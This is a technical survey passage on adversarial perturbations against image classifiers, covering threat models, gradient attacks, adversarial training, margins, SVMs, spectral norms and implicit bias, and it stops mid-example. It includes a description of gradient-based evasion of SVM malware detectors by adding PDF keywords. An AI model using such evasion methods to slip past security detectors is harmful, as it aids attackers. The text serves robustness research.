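# Margin maximisation and Parseval-style spectral regularisation as defences against adversarial perturbations

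## Adversarial perturbations, margins and spectral norms

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier misclassify it. In most of the research, the classifier is a neural network that classifies images, and the change is usually too faint for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these altered inputs "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on the field by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), Biggio and colleagues independently found the same weakness in both neural networks and support vector machines, an older kind of classifier.

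A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each class, and an input far from the border of its region is hard to push across. Two families of defence build on this geometry. Margin maximisation trains the network to put more distance between its training inputs and the border. Spectral regularisation limits how strongly each layer can amplify a change on its way from input to output; Parseval networks are an early example.

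### Networks and datasets

A network receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, normally scaled between 0 and 1. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies a simple nonlinear function, most commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class.

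Four datasets recur. MNIST has 60,000 greyscale training images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size but in 100 classes, so each class has a tenth as many examples. The version of ImageNet that most papers use has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, at a much higher resolution. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the best accuracies without an adversary as 99.5% on CIFAR-10, 96.1% on CIFAR-100 and 91.0% on ImageNet.

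### Threat models and norms

A robustness guarantee covers only perturbations up to a stated size, so a defence needs a threat model, which consists of a norm to measure size and a limit. The l2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard of defences with fixed limits. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 these are 8/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2; for ImageNet the limit is 4/255 in l-infinity. Since image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, a limit of 8/255 lets every value change by up to eight steps.

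The two norms allow different perturbations. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a perturbation that moves all of them by 8/255 has an l2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 limit. But an l2 limit of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single value by half its full range, which the l-infinity limit forbids. Robustness in one norm therefore does not guarantee robustness in the other. Croce and colleagues treat both kinds of robustness as necessary but not sufficient, because an attacker might also rotate an image or shift its colours.

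For a linear score w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, the worst perturbation has an exact formula. Among all perturbations of l2 length at most ε, the most damaging one points along w and changes the score by ε times the l2 norm of w. Under an l-infinity limit of ε, the attacker moves every coordinate by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which changes the score by ε times the l1 norm of w, the sum of the absolute weights. In both cases, the norm on the weights is the dual of the norm on the perturbation. The l2 norm is its own dual, and the l1 and l-infinity norms are duals of each other. *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning* (Guo and Zhang, 2021) gives the general rule that the dual of the lp norm is the lq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

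This arithmetic partly explains why invisible changes have such large effects. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that if n weights have average size m, an l-infinity perturbation of size ε can move the score by εmn. This amount grows with the number of inputs even though ε stays fixed. With 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and a limit of 8/255, the score can move by about 0.96, although each input contributes at most about 0.0003. Random noise does not have this effect because its contributions tend to cancel.

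### How attacks search

A deep network is nonlinear, and no formula gives its worst perturbation, so attacks search for one, usually by following the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, treats the loss as if it were linear around the input and takes one step:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

For logistic regression, a linear classifier, this step is the worst l-infinity perturbation. It raised the error rate of such a classifier from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25 on the task of telling handwritten 3s from 7s. For deep networks the step only approximates the worst perturbation, but a larger network trained on MNIST still misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes a variant for an l2 limit,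 in which the attacker divides the gradient by its l2 norm instead of taking signs.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps, and if a step takes the perturbed image outside the allowed region, PGD moves it back to the nearest allowed point. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

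That turned out to be too hopeful, at least for PGD as people commonly ran it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many failures to a fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. Their replacement, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that survived the ones before:

- PGD with automatic step sizes, raising the cross-entropy loss;
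- the same search with a loss built from ratios of logit differences;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class;
- Square Attack, which queries the network's outputs and uses no gradients.

They applied it to more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. Robustness figures from before 2020 that rest on FGSM or a short PGD run are therefore somewhat suspect.

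### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to train on attacked inputs. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the weights, x an image, y its label and S the set of allowed perturbations. The attacker chooses a perturbation in S to maximise the loss, and the defender chooses θ to minimise that maximum. In practice, training uses PGD to perturb each batch of images, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed copies. It then repeats the process with new perturbations because the network has changed.

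If the inner maximum were computed exactly, a low value would rule out successful attacks on the training data. PGD only approximates this maximum, so the procedure minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as Brau and colleagues put it, and gives no guarantee of robustness, however well the network resists attacks in tests.

Adversarial training withstands attacks better than most alternatives. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on FGSM examples and cut the error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same size left it at 86% or more. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues reported 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attacks. In Bunzel's 2026 comparison, the most robust CIFAR-10 model keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

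Robust models are less accurate on ordinary images. That same model classifies 93.6% of unperturbed test images correctly, 5.9 points below the best undefended network. Across all 98 models that Bunzel compared under this threat model, the average shortfall is 12 points, or 7.6 when measured against an undefended network of the same or a similar design. Much of the 12-point shortfall therefore comes from comparing robust networks with undefended ones of better design.

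### Three quantities named "margin"

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest logits are equal. The input margin is the distance from an input to the nearest point of that boundary, in a stated norm. Defenders want to enlarge it because no perturbation shorter than the margin can change the prediction. For a linear classifier with two classes, Guo and Zhang give the margin in closed form as the absolute score divided by the dual norm of the weights. If w = (3, 4) and the score is 2, the l2 norm of w is 5 and the l2 margin is 0.4. The l-infinity margin uses the l1 norm of w, which is 7, and is about 0.29. Nobody has a comparable formula for deep networks in general.

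The logit margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. It takes only one run of the network to compute, but by itself it is a poor substitute for the input margin, because it changes when the logits are rescaled and the input margin does not. Suppose a cat image has logits of 2.0 for "cat" and 1.5 for "dog", with no other classes. The logit margin is 0.5. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 10 raises the logits to 20 and 15, and the logit margin to 5. The same class still wins at every input, so the decision boundary and the input margin stay the same. The softmax probability of "cat" rises from 62% to 99.3%, so the network becomes much more confident without becoming harder to fool.

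Large logits can make a weak network look robust. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks as the probability of the correct class approaches 1, and it becomes exactly zero once that probability is rounded to 1, leaving PGD without a direction for its next step. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant changed no decision but let the same attack estimate robustness much more accurately. The ratio-based loss in AutoAttack avoids the problem because a common factor in the logits cancels.

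A normalised margin removes the arbitrary scale by dividing the logit margin by a measure of the size of the weights. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, study networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L; for a ReLU network without bias terms, L is the number of layers. They divide the smallest logit margin over the training set by the Lth power of the l2 norm of all the weights. In a three-layer network, doubling every weight multiplies both quantities by eight, so the ratio does not change. Theoretical bounds on generalisation, or how well a network will do on new data, also need a normalised margin. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) shows, by rescaling the top layer, that a bound based on raw logit margins cannot be valid.

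For a linear classifier, dividing the output margin by the right norm of the weights gives the input margin exactly. In a deep network, a normalised margin is not a distance in input space, and its relation to the input margin depends on how much the layers stretch a perturbation.

### Singular values, spectral norms and Lipschitz constants

A matrix stretches vectors by different amounts in different directions. It maps the sphere of all vectors of length 1 to an ellipsoid, which may be flattened. The half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes are the matrix's singular values, and the largest of them is the spectral norm. A matrix that triples the first coordinate and halves the second has singular values 3 and 0.5, so its spectral norm is 3.

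The Lipschitz constant extends this idea from matrices to functions. It is the smallest number L such that, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

When inputs and outputs are both measured in the l2 norm, the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix. The bias doesn't affect this constant because it cancels when one output is subtracted from another. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, since replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two numbers further apart.

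Applying the inequality one layer at a time gives a bound for the whole network. If the first layer has Lipschitz constant L₁, it maps two inputs at distance d to outputs at most L₁d apart. The second layer, with constant L₂, maps these to outputs at most L₂L₁d apart, and so on. The Lipschitz constant of the network is therefore at most the product of the constants of its layers.

*Parseval Networks* (2017) notes that a network's Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with depth. Twenty layers of spectral norm 1.5 can amplify a perturbation by a factor of up to 1.5²⁰, about 3,300, while twenty layers of spectral norm 1 cannot amplify it at all. A perturbation of l2 length 36/255, or 0.14, could then move the logits by as much as 470 in the first network and by no more than 0.14 in the second.

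The idea of defending a network this way goes back to Szegedy and colleagues. Alongside their adversarial examples, they proved the product bound for ReLU networks and computed the norm of each layer of AlexNet, an eight-layer ImageNet classifier that was then among the best. The norms ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 793,000. Szegedy and colleagues noted that a small enough bound rules out adversarial examples, though a large one does not prove that they exist, and suggested penalising the layers' bounds during training.

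The product of the layers' spectral norms can be a very loose bound on a network's Lipschitz constant. It is calculated as if the direction one layer stretches most were also the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one matrix triples the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse. The product of their spectral norms is 9, but together they stretch every vector by only 1.5. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) compared computed bounds with sampled ratios of output change to input change for real networks. For one trained AlexNet, the bound was about 2,510, while the largest sampled ratio was 0.00732. For GoogLeNet, a deeper network, the two figures were 9.67 trillion and 0.048. Sampling can miss the worst pair of inputs, so the true constants lie somewhere between, but bounds this large are useless as guarantees.

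Spectral norms can also be used to normalise margins. In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) trained a version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The raw logit margins of the two networks looked similar. But when the margins were divided by a complexity measure (the product of the spectral norms times a correction factor), they were visibly smaller for the network trained on random labels. The paper is about generalisation rather than adversarial attacks, but the experiment gives the same reason not to interpret a logit margin whose scale is unknown.

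### Attacked and certified accuracy

True robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation the threat model allows. Computing it exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, as Croce and colleagues note, so researchers bound it from above and below.

An attack that finds a perturbation that changes the prediction proves that the network is not robust at that image, but if it finds none, a better attack might still succeed. The share of images still classified correctly under attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and it can only fall as attacks improve.

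Certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy. A certificate proves that no perturbation within some distance, the certified radius, changes the prediction. The simplest kind computes this radius by dividing the logit margin by the Lipschitz constant, up to a fixed factor. When the proof fails, the image may still be safe, because the bound behind the proof may be loose. Suppose that a network classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly and that, of those 90, AutoAttack breaks 25 and certificates at the same radius cover 40. True robust accuracy on the test set is then between 40% and 65%.

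Brau and colleagues observe that a network may be hard to fool without there being any way to prove it, while a linear classifier always has an exact certificate, though its radius may be tiny. A certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays the same within the certified radius, even if it is wrong, so certified robust accuracy counts only certified images that the network also classifies correctly.

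## The support vector machine and worst-case perturbations

A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that places a flat boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points. Vapnik solved the case of perfectly separable classes in the 1960s, and *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) extended the method to overlapping classes. For a linear SVM, the input margin has an exact formula and training maximises it directly, so it is the most direct test of whether a large margin protects against an adversary.

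### Why small weights mean a large distance

Suppose each training input xᵢ has a label yᵢ of +1 or −1, and the classifier predicts the sign of w·x + b. The decision boundary is the hyperplane w·x + b = 0. The l2 distance from an input x to this hyperplane is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂, as in the previous section.

With w = (3, 4) and b = 0, the point x = (2, 1) has a score of 10. Since ‖w‖₂ is 5, its l2 distance to the boundary is 2, and the nearest boundary point is (0.8, −0.6). An attacker with an l-infinity limit lowers both coordinates by the same amount. Each unit of change lowers the score by 7, so the boundary is 10/7, or about 1.43, away. An attacker with an l1 limit changes only the second coordinate, which has the larger weight, and needs a change of 10/4 = 2.5 to reach the boundary.

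Rescaling w and b together does not move the hyperplane, so the SVM fixes the scale by demanding a score of at least 1 on the correct side:

yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every i

At the solution, the closest training points meet this condition with equality, because otherwise w could shrink further. Their distance from the hyperplane is then 1/‖w‖₂, so minimising ‖w‖₂ maximises this distance. If (2, 1) were the closest point in the example, the rescaled weights would be (0.3, 0.4), with norm 0.5, and the point's distance would still be 1/0.5 = 2.

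The hard-margin SVM thus minimises ½‖w‖₂² under these constraints. Squaring the norm does not change the minimiser, but it makes the problem a quadratic program, which can be solved efficiently. Cortes and Vapnik show that the solution w is a weighted sum of the support vectors, the training points that meet their constraints with equality. Deleting any other point would leave the classifier unchanged. Plain gradient descent on a linear classifier tends towards the same hyperplane even without a margin term in its loss, as the next section explains.

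The most robust hyperplane depends on the norm used to measure the adversary's perturbations. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) restates a result from robust optimisation that, for separable data, the linear classifier that withstands the largest perturbation of every training point is the one whose w has the smallest dual norm under the SVM's margin constraints. For example, with one positive point at (2, 1) and one negative point at (−2, −1), the ordinary SVM chooses w in the direction (2, 1), which gives an l2 margin of 2.24 and an l-infinity margin of 1.67. Minimising the l1 norm of w instead gives the direction (1, 0), which raises the l-infinity margin to 2 and lowers the l2 margin to 2.

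### Soft margins

No hyperplane satisfies the constraints when the classes overlap. Finding the one with the fewest training errors is NP-complete in general, so Cortes and Vapnik penalised the size of the violations instead of their number. In the form now standard, the soft-margin SVM minimises

½‖w‖₂² + C · Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

The second term is the hinge loss. It is zero for a point that scores at least 1 on the correct side and grows in proportion to the shortfall for any other point. The constant C controls the trade-off between this loss and the size of the weights. A smaller C allows more points to fall short but gives smaller weights.

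When the classes overlap, 1/‖w‖₂ is the half-width of a band around the boundary and no longer the distance to the nearest training point. Some training points lie inside the band or on the wrong side of it.

### A disturbance budget shared by the whole training set

The weight penalty looks like a preference for simple classifiers. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that it is also a defence against a particular adversary. They considered two problems. One is the regularised SVM:

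min over w, b of [ c‖w‖₂ + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)) ]

The other has no penalty on the weights, but an adversary shifts the training points by δ₁, …, δₘ before the loss is computed:

min over w, b of max over Σᵢ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ c of Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ − δᵢ) + b))

If no hyperplane separates the training data, the two problems have the same solutions. The theorem also holds for other norms, in which case the penalty on the weights uses the dual of the norm that measures the disturbance. The penalty is ‖w‖ rather than the usual SVM's ‖w‖², but this only changes which value of the trade-off constant gives which classifier.

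The proof fixes any w and b and bounds how much the adversary can raise the loss. A shift of length ‖δᵢ‖₂ changes the score of point i by at most ‖w‖₂‖δᵢ‖₂, and the hinge loss never rises faster than the score falls. Summed over all points, the loss therefore rises by at most c‖w‖₂. The adversary can reach this limit. Since the data are not separable, at least one point is on the wrong side, where any further drop in score raises the hinge loss by the same amount. Using the whole budget on that point raises the loss by exactly c‖w‖₂. The two objectives are therefore equal for every w and b, not just at the minimum.

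The second half of the argument fails if no point is misclassified. Suppose every point scores 10 on the correct side, with w = (3, 4) and c = 0.1. The worst shift lowers one score to 9.5, so the hinge loss stays at zero. The penalty c‖w‖₂, however, is 0.5. For separable data, the regularised objective is therefore only an upper bound on the adversarial one. The unregularised adversarial problem also no longer selects for the widest margin, because any hyperplane whose margin exceeds c can reach zero loss with large enough weights.

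The budget c limits the sum of all the shifts. An adversary who may move only one point, by up to c, produces the same worst case, and Xu and colleagues show that the theorem covers this adversary too. They wanted to model noise, and it would be too pessimistic to assume that noise moves every sample in its most damaging direction at once. They then used the result to explain why SVMs do well on new data. With enough training data, almost every test point is a slightly shifted copy of some training point with the same label. The survey *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) presents the theorem alongside similar ones for two standard forms of penalised linear regression.

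### An adversary who moves every point

An attacker at test time has no shared budget. Whoever alters one image can alter the next by just as much, so the matching training problem lets every point move by ε. For a linear classifier the inner maximum again has an exact formula, and each point's loss becomes

max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + ε‖w‖∗)

where ‖w‖∗ is the dual norm of w. The norm now sits inside each hinge term, where it counts only if the point is close enough to the boundary for the perturbation to matter. Three points show the difference, again with w = (3, 4), an l2 threat and a limit of 0.1, so that the largest possible change in score is 0.5.

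| Score on the correct side | Loss without an adversary | Shared budget of 0.1 | Every point moves by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| −0.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Total | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

The first point is safe and adds nothing to the loss under either adversary. The second adds to the loss only when every point may move. A penalty outside the hinge terms would cover this stronger adversary only if c were ε times the number of training points. With three points that penalty is 1.5, although the true increase is 0.8, and with 60,000 points it could be much larger than the rest of the loss. Xu and colleagues call such a penalty overly conservative. Their theorem is correct, but it does not imply that an ordinary SVM is robust to an attacker who can perturb every input by ε.

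Putting the norm inside the hinge terms requires choosing ε. If the data are separable and ε is smaller than the best margin, several hyperplanes can reach zero loss, and the loss does not favour the one with the widest margin. Faghri and colleagues note that if ε is very large, the learner can do no better than predict the more frequent label for every input. The hard-margin SVM avoids this choice by maximising the tolerated distance.

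### What kernels do to the margin

Few interesting problems have a flat boundary. *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers* (Boser, Guyon and Vapnik, 1992) combined the maximum-margin method with kernels. A function Φ maps each input to a point in a feature space, often with a very large number of dimensions, and the SVM finds the best hyperplane there. Training and prediction need only inner products between these points, which a kernel function k(x, x′) = Φ(x)·Φ(x′) computes directly, so the computer never has to construct Φ(x). Cortes and Vapnik illustrate the saving with polynomials of degree 4 or 5 in 200 inputs, which may require hyperplanes in a billion-dimensional space.

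The SVM maximises the margin between the mapped points, while an attacker changes the original input. How the two distances relate depends on the kernel. The squared distance between Φ(x) and Φ(x′) is k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′). For the Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖₂²), an input perturbation of l2 length r moves the mapped point by

√(2 − 2·exp(−γr²))

Solving for r converts a feature-space margin m below √2 into a distance that no successful input attack can undercut:

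r = √( (1/γ) · ln( 2 / (2 − m²) ) )

*Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) lists such conversions for five kernels, but its Gaussian entry has m where this calculation gives m². For margins below 1, the printed entry gives too large a radius.

A Gaussian SVM trained on one positive and one negative point at distance 2 puts its boundary halfway between them by symmetry, so the true input margin is 1 for every γ. With γ = 0.25, the feature-space margin is 0.56, which guarantees an input distance of 0.83. With γ = 25, the feature-space margin grows to 0.71, but the guaranteed distance shrinks to 0.11. A larger margin in feature space can therefore come with a weaker guarantee in input space, and the guarantee can fall far short of the true distance. This gap arises because most directions in feature space correspond to no change in the input,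 so a defence against every feature-space perturbation also guards against many that no attacker can produce.

With some kernels, however, the feature-space margin gives no protection against input perturbations. Xu and colleagues give the example of a kernel that equals 1 when its two inputs are identical and 0 otherwise. An SVM with this kernel can fit its training data perfectly, but the slightest change to a training input moves its mapped point a distance of √2, and the classifier gives the same answer for every input it has not seen. Their theorem extends to feature space under the same condition, that the mapped data are not separable. But with a Gaussian kernel the mapped data are always separable, so the weight penalty is again only an upper bound.

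Feature-space training can still help in practice. Ribeiro and colleagues let an adversary move every mapped point in a regression problem, and the norm of the learned function appeared inside each squared error, just as ‖w‖∗ appears inside each hinge term. They tested the method on Abalone, a small shellfish dataset, and measured R², the share of variation that a model explains. Under an l-infinity attack of size 0.1, ordinary kernel ridge regression scored −0.16, which is worse than always guessing the average. Their most heavily protected model scored 0.30, and models trained on perturbed inputs did no better than −0.11. However, this protection lowered R² on unperturbed data from 0.57 to 0.38. A later section returns to kernel norms, which also give a theoretical reason for spectral penalties in deep networks.

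### Attacks on trained SVMs

Large margins did not stop the early attacks. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradient descent to evade both linear and kernel SVMs. Their attack starts from a malicious input and repeatedly changes it to lower the classifier's score, within a limit on the total change. It applies to any kernel with a computable gradient. An optional second term in the attack's objective, which they call mimicry, moves the input towards regions that contain many legitimate examples.

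A first demonstration made a linear SVM trained on 100 MNIST digits classify a handwritten 3 as a 7. The attack could change the grey levels by at most 5,000 in total, about 2.5% of the full range summed over all pixels. Without mimicry, the altered digit looked only faintly like a 7, but the SVM reliably misclassified it.

Their main test was detecting malware in PDF files. They used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, and represented each by its counts of about 100 structural keywords. Deleting keywords from a PDF can break it, so the attacker could only add them. When the linear SVM was set to wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless files, adding 5 to 10 keywords almost always evaded it.

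The value of C made no difference to this result, so trading training errors for smaller weights did not help. One reason is that the number of added keywords is an l1 distance, and robustness to an l1 attacker depends on the largest single weight, which an SVM with an l2 penalty does not control directly. The attack on the linear SVM kept adding the keyword with the most useful weight, usually "/Linearized", until that keyword's count reached the cap of 100, and then moved on to the next.

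SVMs with a Gaussian kernel were somewhat harder to evade, though mimicry made evading at least one of them much easier. Keeping the detector secret offered little protection, because an attacker with only 100 sample files and the detector's classifications of them could train a substitute SVM, attack that, and succeed almost as often on the real one. The small neural networks in the same experiment seemed much harder to evade, but mainly because their output was nearly flat far from the boundary, which left gradient descent without a usable gradient.

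More recent measurements are more favourable to kernel classifiers. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compared them with ordinary neural networks on several image datasets. Kernel SVMs generally lost accuracy more slowly than networks without adversarial training as the attack grew stronger. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, an SVM with a Gaussian kernel kept 16.2% accuracy at an l-infinity limit of 40/255. Kernel logistic regression, which also uses a Gaussian kernel but with cross-entropy instead of hinge loss, kept 73.4%, although it was less accurate than nearly all the other models on unperturbed images. Maximising the margin in feature space therefore evidently did not produce the most robust classifier possible with this type of kernel.

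The 73.4% may be too high, because all the white-box attacks in the study worked by raising the cross-entropy loss, which Croce and Hein had found unreliable when gradients vanish. Yadav and colleagues checked for this problem with an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs, and found no sign of it in their standard kernel machines. But such an attack could also stall where the output is flat. They also report that a shorter length scale (a larger γ) made kernel machines more robust. The feature-space guarantee would suggest the opposite, and they describe the bound behind it as often over-conservative.

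### Why the largest margin can be too small

The SVM finds the largest margin that the data and the type of classifier allow, but this may be smaller than the perturbation an attacker can make. In the formulation of Faghri and colleagues, the optimisation determines the tolerated ε. If the largest possible margin is 0.05 and the threat model allows perturbations of 0.1, the attacker can push at least one training point across any hyperplane the learner chooses.

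High dimension makes this more likely for l-infinity attacks. On a CIFAR-10 image, an l-infinity perturbation of size ε can have an l2 length of 55ε, so an l2 margin of 1 guarantees an l-infinity margin of only 0.018, or about 4.6/255, which is below the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. The l-infinity margin equals this guaranteed minimum when all the weights have the same absolute value. The same problem affected the logistic regression that Goodfellow and colleagues fooled on almost every digit.

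The hard-margin guarantee applies only to the training points, so a test image can lie closer to the boundary than any support vector, or on the wrong side of it.

A linear classifier's margin can also be much smaller than the distance between the classes would allow. For example, if there are positive points at (−3, 0.1) and (3, 0.1) and a negative point at (0, 0), the negative point is about 3 units from each positive one. But any line that separates the classes must pass through the gap of 0.1 between the origin and the line joining the positive points, so the best linear margin is 0.05. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point can have a bent boundary, and it gives all three points a margin of about 1.5. Deep networks can bend their boundaries in this way too, but minimising the norm of their weights does not in general maximise the distance to the boundary. The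 linearised margin, described in a later section, approximates this distance using the network's gradient and reduces to the SVM's formula when the classifier is linear.

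## Gradient descent and the margin it maximises by default

Gradient descent on cross-entropy drives a classifier towards large margins, even though cross-entropy, unlike the SVM objective, has no margin term. When many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly, the training algorithm determines which one the classifier ends up with. Its tendency to favour certain settings is called its implicit bias. For linear classifiers, gradient descent favours the largest distance from the training points to the boundary. For deeper networks, the theory concerns the normalised margin, which can be large even when inputs lie close to the decision boundary.

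### Linear classifiers drift towards the SVM

With two classes, cross-entropy becomes the logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−y w·x)). On separable data this loss has no minimum. Once w separates the classes, a longer w in the same direction always has a lower loss, so training makes the weights grow without limit. Only the direction of w matters for the predictions. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that for every separable dataset, every starting point and every small enough step size, the weights after t steps are

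w(t) = ŵ · ln t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the hard-margin SVM solution and the remainder ρ(t) grows at most like ln ln t. The direction of w(t) therefore converges to that of ŵ.

This happens because the loss has an exponential tail. A training point with a high score s on the correct side contributes to the gradient in proportion to about e^(−s). If two points score 5 and 8, the lower-scoring one contributes about 20 times as much. After the weights double, the scores are 10 and 16, and it contributes about 400 times as much. Eventually only the points with the lowest scores matter, and w becomes a weighted sum of them, like the SVM's weighted sum of support vectors.

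The theorem covers classifiers without a bias term. Adding a bias as an extra constant input gives a slightly different solution, because the margin problem then penalises b² as well. In a small experiment, gradient descent with momentum converged to the same separator as without it, but Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, converged to a different one.

The margin converges very slowly to its maximum. Over t steps, the loss falls like 1/t, but the gap between the current margin and the maximum shrinks only like 1/ln t, so halving the gap requires squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million. Guo and Zhang conclude that ordinary training can hardly reach the maximum margin in practice.

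Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a case their theorem does not cover. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while the loss on the same images rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The weights were still growing, which made the network more confident in its remaining mistakes.

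### The margin problem in parameter space

Lyu and Li extended the theory to homogeneous networks, whose output scales with a fixed power of the weights. Write θ for all the weights together and Φ(θ; x) for the network's output on x, whose sign gives the predicted class. The counterpart of the hard-margin SVM is

minimise ½‖θ‖₂² subject to yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i

Solving this problem is equivalent to maximising the normalised margin. For a linear classifier without a bias, it is the SVM problem.

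Lyu and Li did not prove that training solves it. They proved that any direction in which the weights settle is the direction of a point that satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which every solution must meet. The conditions require a number λᵢ for each training point such that:

- yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i. All training points score at least 1 on the correct side.
- θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇θΦ(θ; xᵢ). The weights are a weighted sum of the directions that would raise each point's score fastest, so to first order no change can shrink the weights without lowering the score of some point that counts.
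- λᵢ ≥ 0 for every i. A training point can pull the weights only towards a higher score for itself.
- λᵢ = 0 whenever yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ) > 1. Only points that score exactly 1 count, like the support vectors of an SVM.

Satisfying the KKT conditions guarantees the largest possible margin for a linear classifier, but in a nonlinear network, a point that satisfies them may not be even a local optimum.

The result assumes a loss with an exponential tail, such as cross-entropy, and that training at some point reaches a loss low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training point correctly. For ReLU networks it covers only gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, because the version for ordinary gradient descent requires a smooth network.

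Dividing the normalised margin by β, the Lipschitz constant of the network with its weights rescaled to norm 1, gives a certified radius, so a larger margin can help against attacks. Lyu and Li tested this on MNIST with a four-layer convolutional network and a learning rate that rose as the loss fell. Between epochs 38 and 10,000, the training loss fell from 10⁻¹⁰ to about 10⁻⁸⁸², and the normalised margin grew 21-fold. Training longer made the network more robust to l2 attacks on both training and test images. But robustness grew less than the normalised margin, and at some perturbation sizes the last 9,000 epochs added little or nothing. Lyu and Li suspected that β had also changed, and suggested combining long training with limits on the Lipschitz constant.

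### Why every KKT point can be easy to fool

Even a network that has fully converged may be far less robust than another network that fits the same data. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved this for two-layer ReLU networks

N(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

in which training adjusts both layers. Each term of the sum is a neuron; call it positive if vⱼ is positive and negative if vⱼ is negative. They assumed that:

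- every input has d coordinates and l2 length √d;
- the inputs are nearly orthogonal, and there are few of them: if p is the largest absolute inner product between two different inputs, the number of training points m is at most (d + 1) / (3(p + 1));
- each of the two classes makes up at least a fixed share of the data.

Any two of these inputs are at most 2√d apart, so no classifier can withstand perturbations much longer than √d. A network can come within a constant factor of this limit if it has one neuron for each training point, with a negative bias that keeps the neuron off at all the other points.

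An example modelled on one in the paper shows how the margin problem can favour a worse network. Let d be 10,000 and take 3,200 training points, half of them positive. Point i has the value 100 in coordinate i and zeros elsewhere. Two networks give every point a score of exactly 1 on the correct side:

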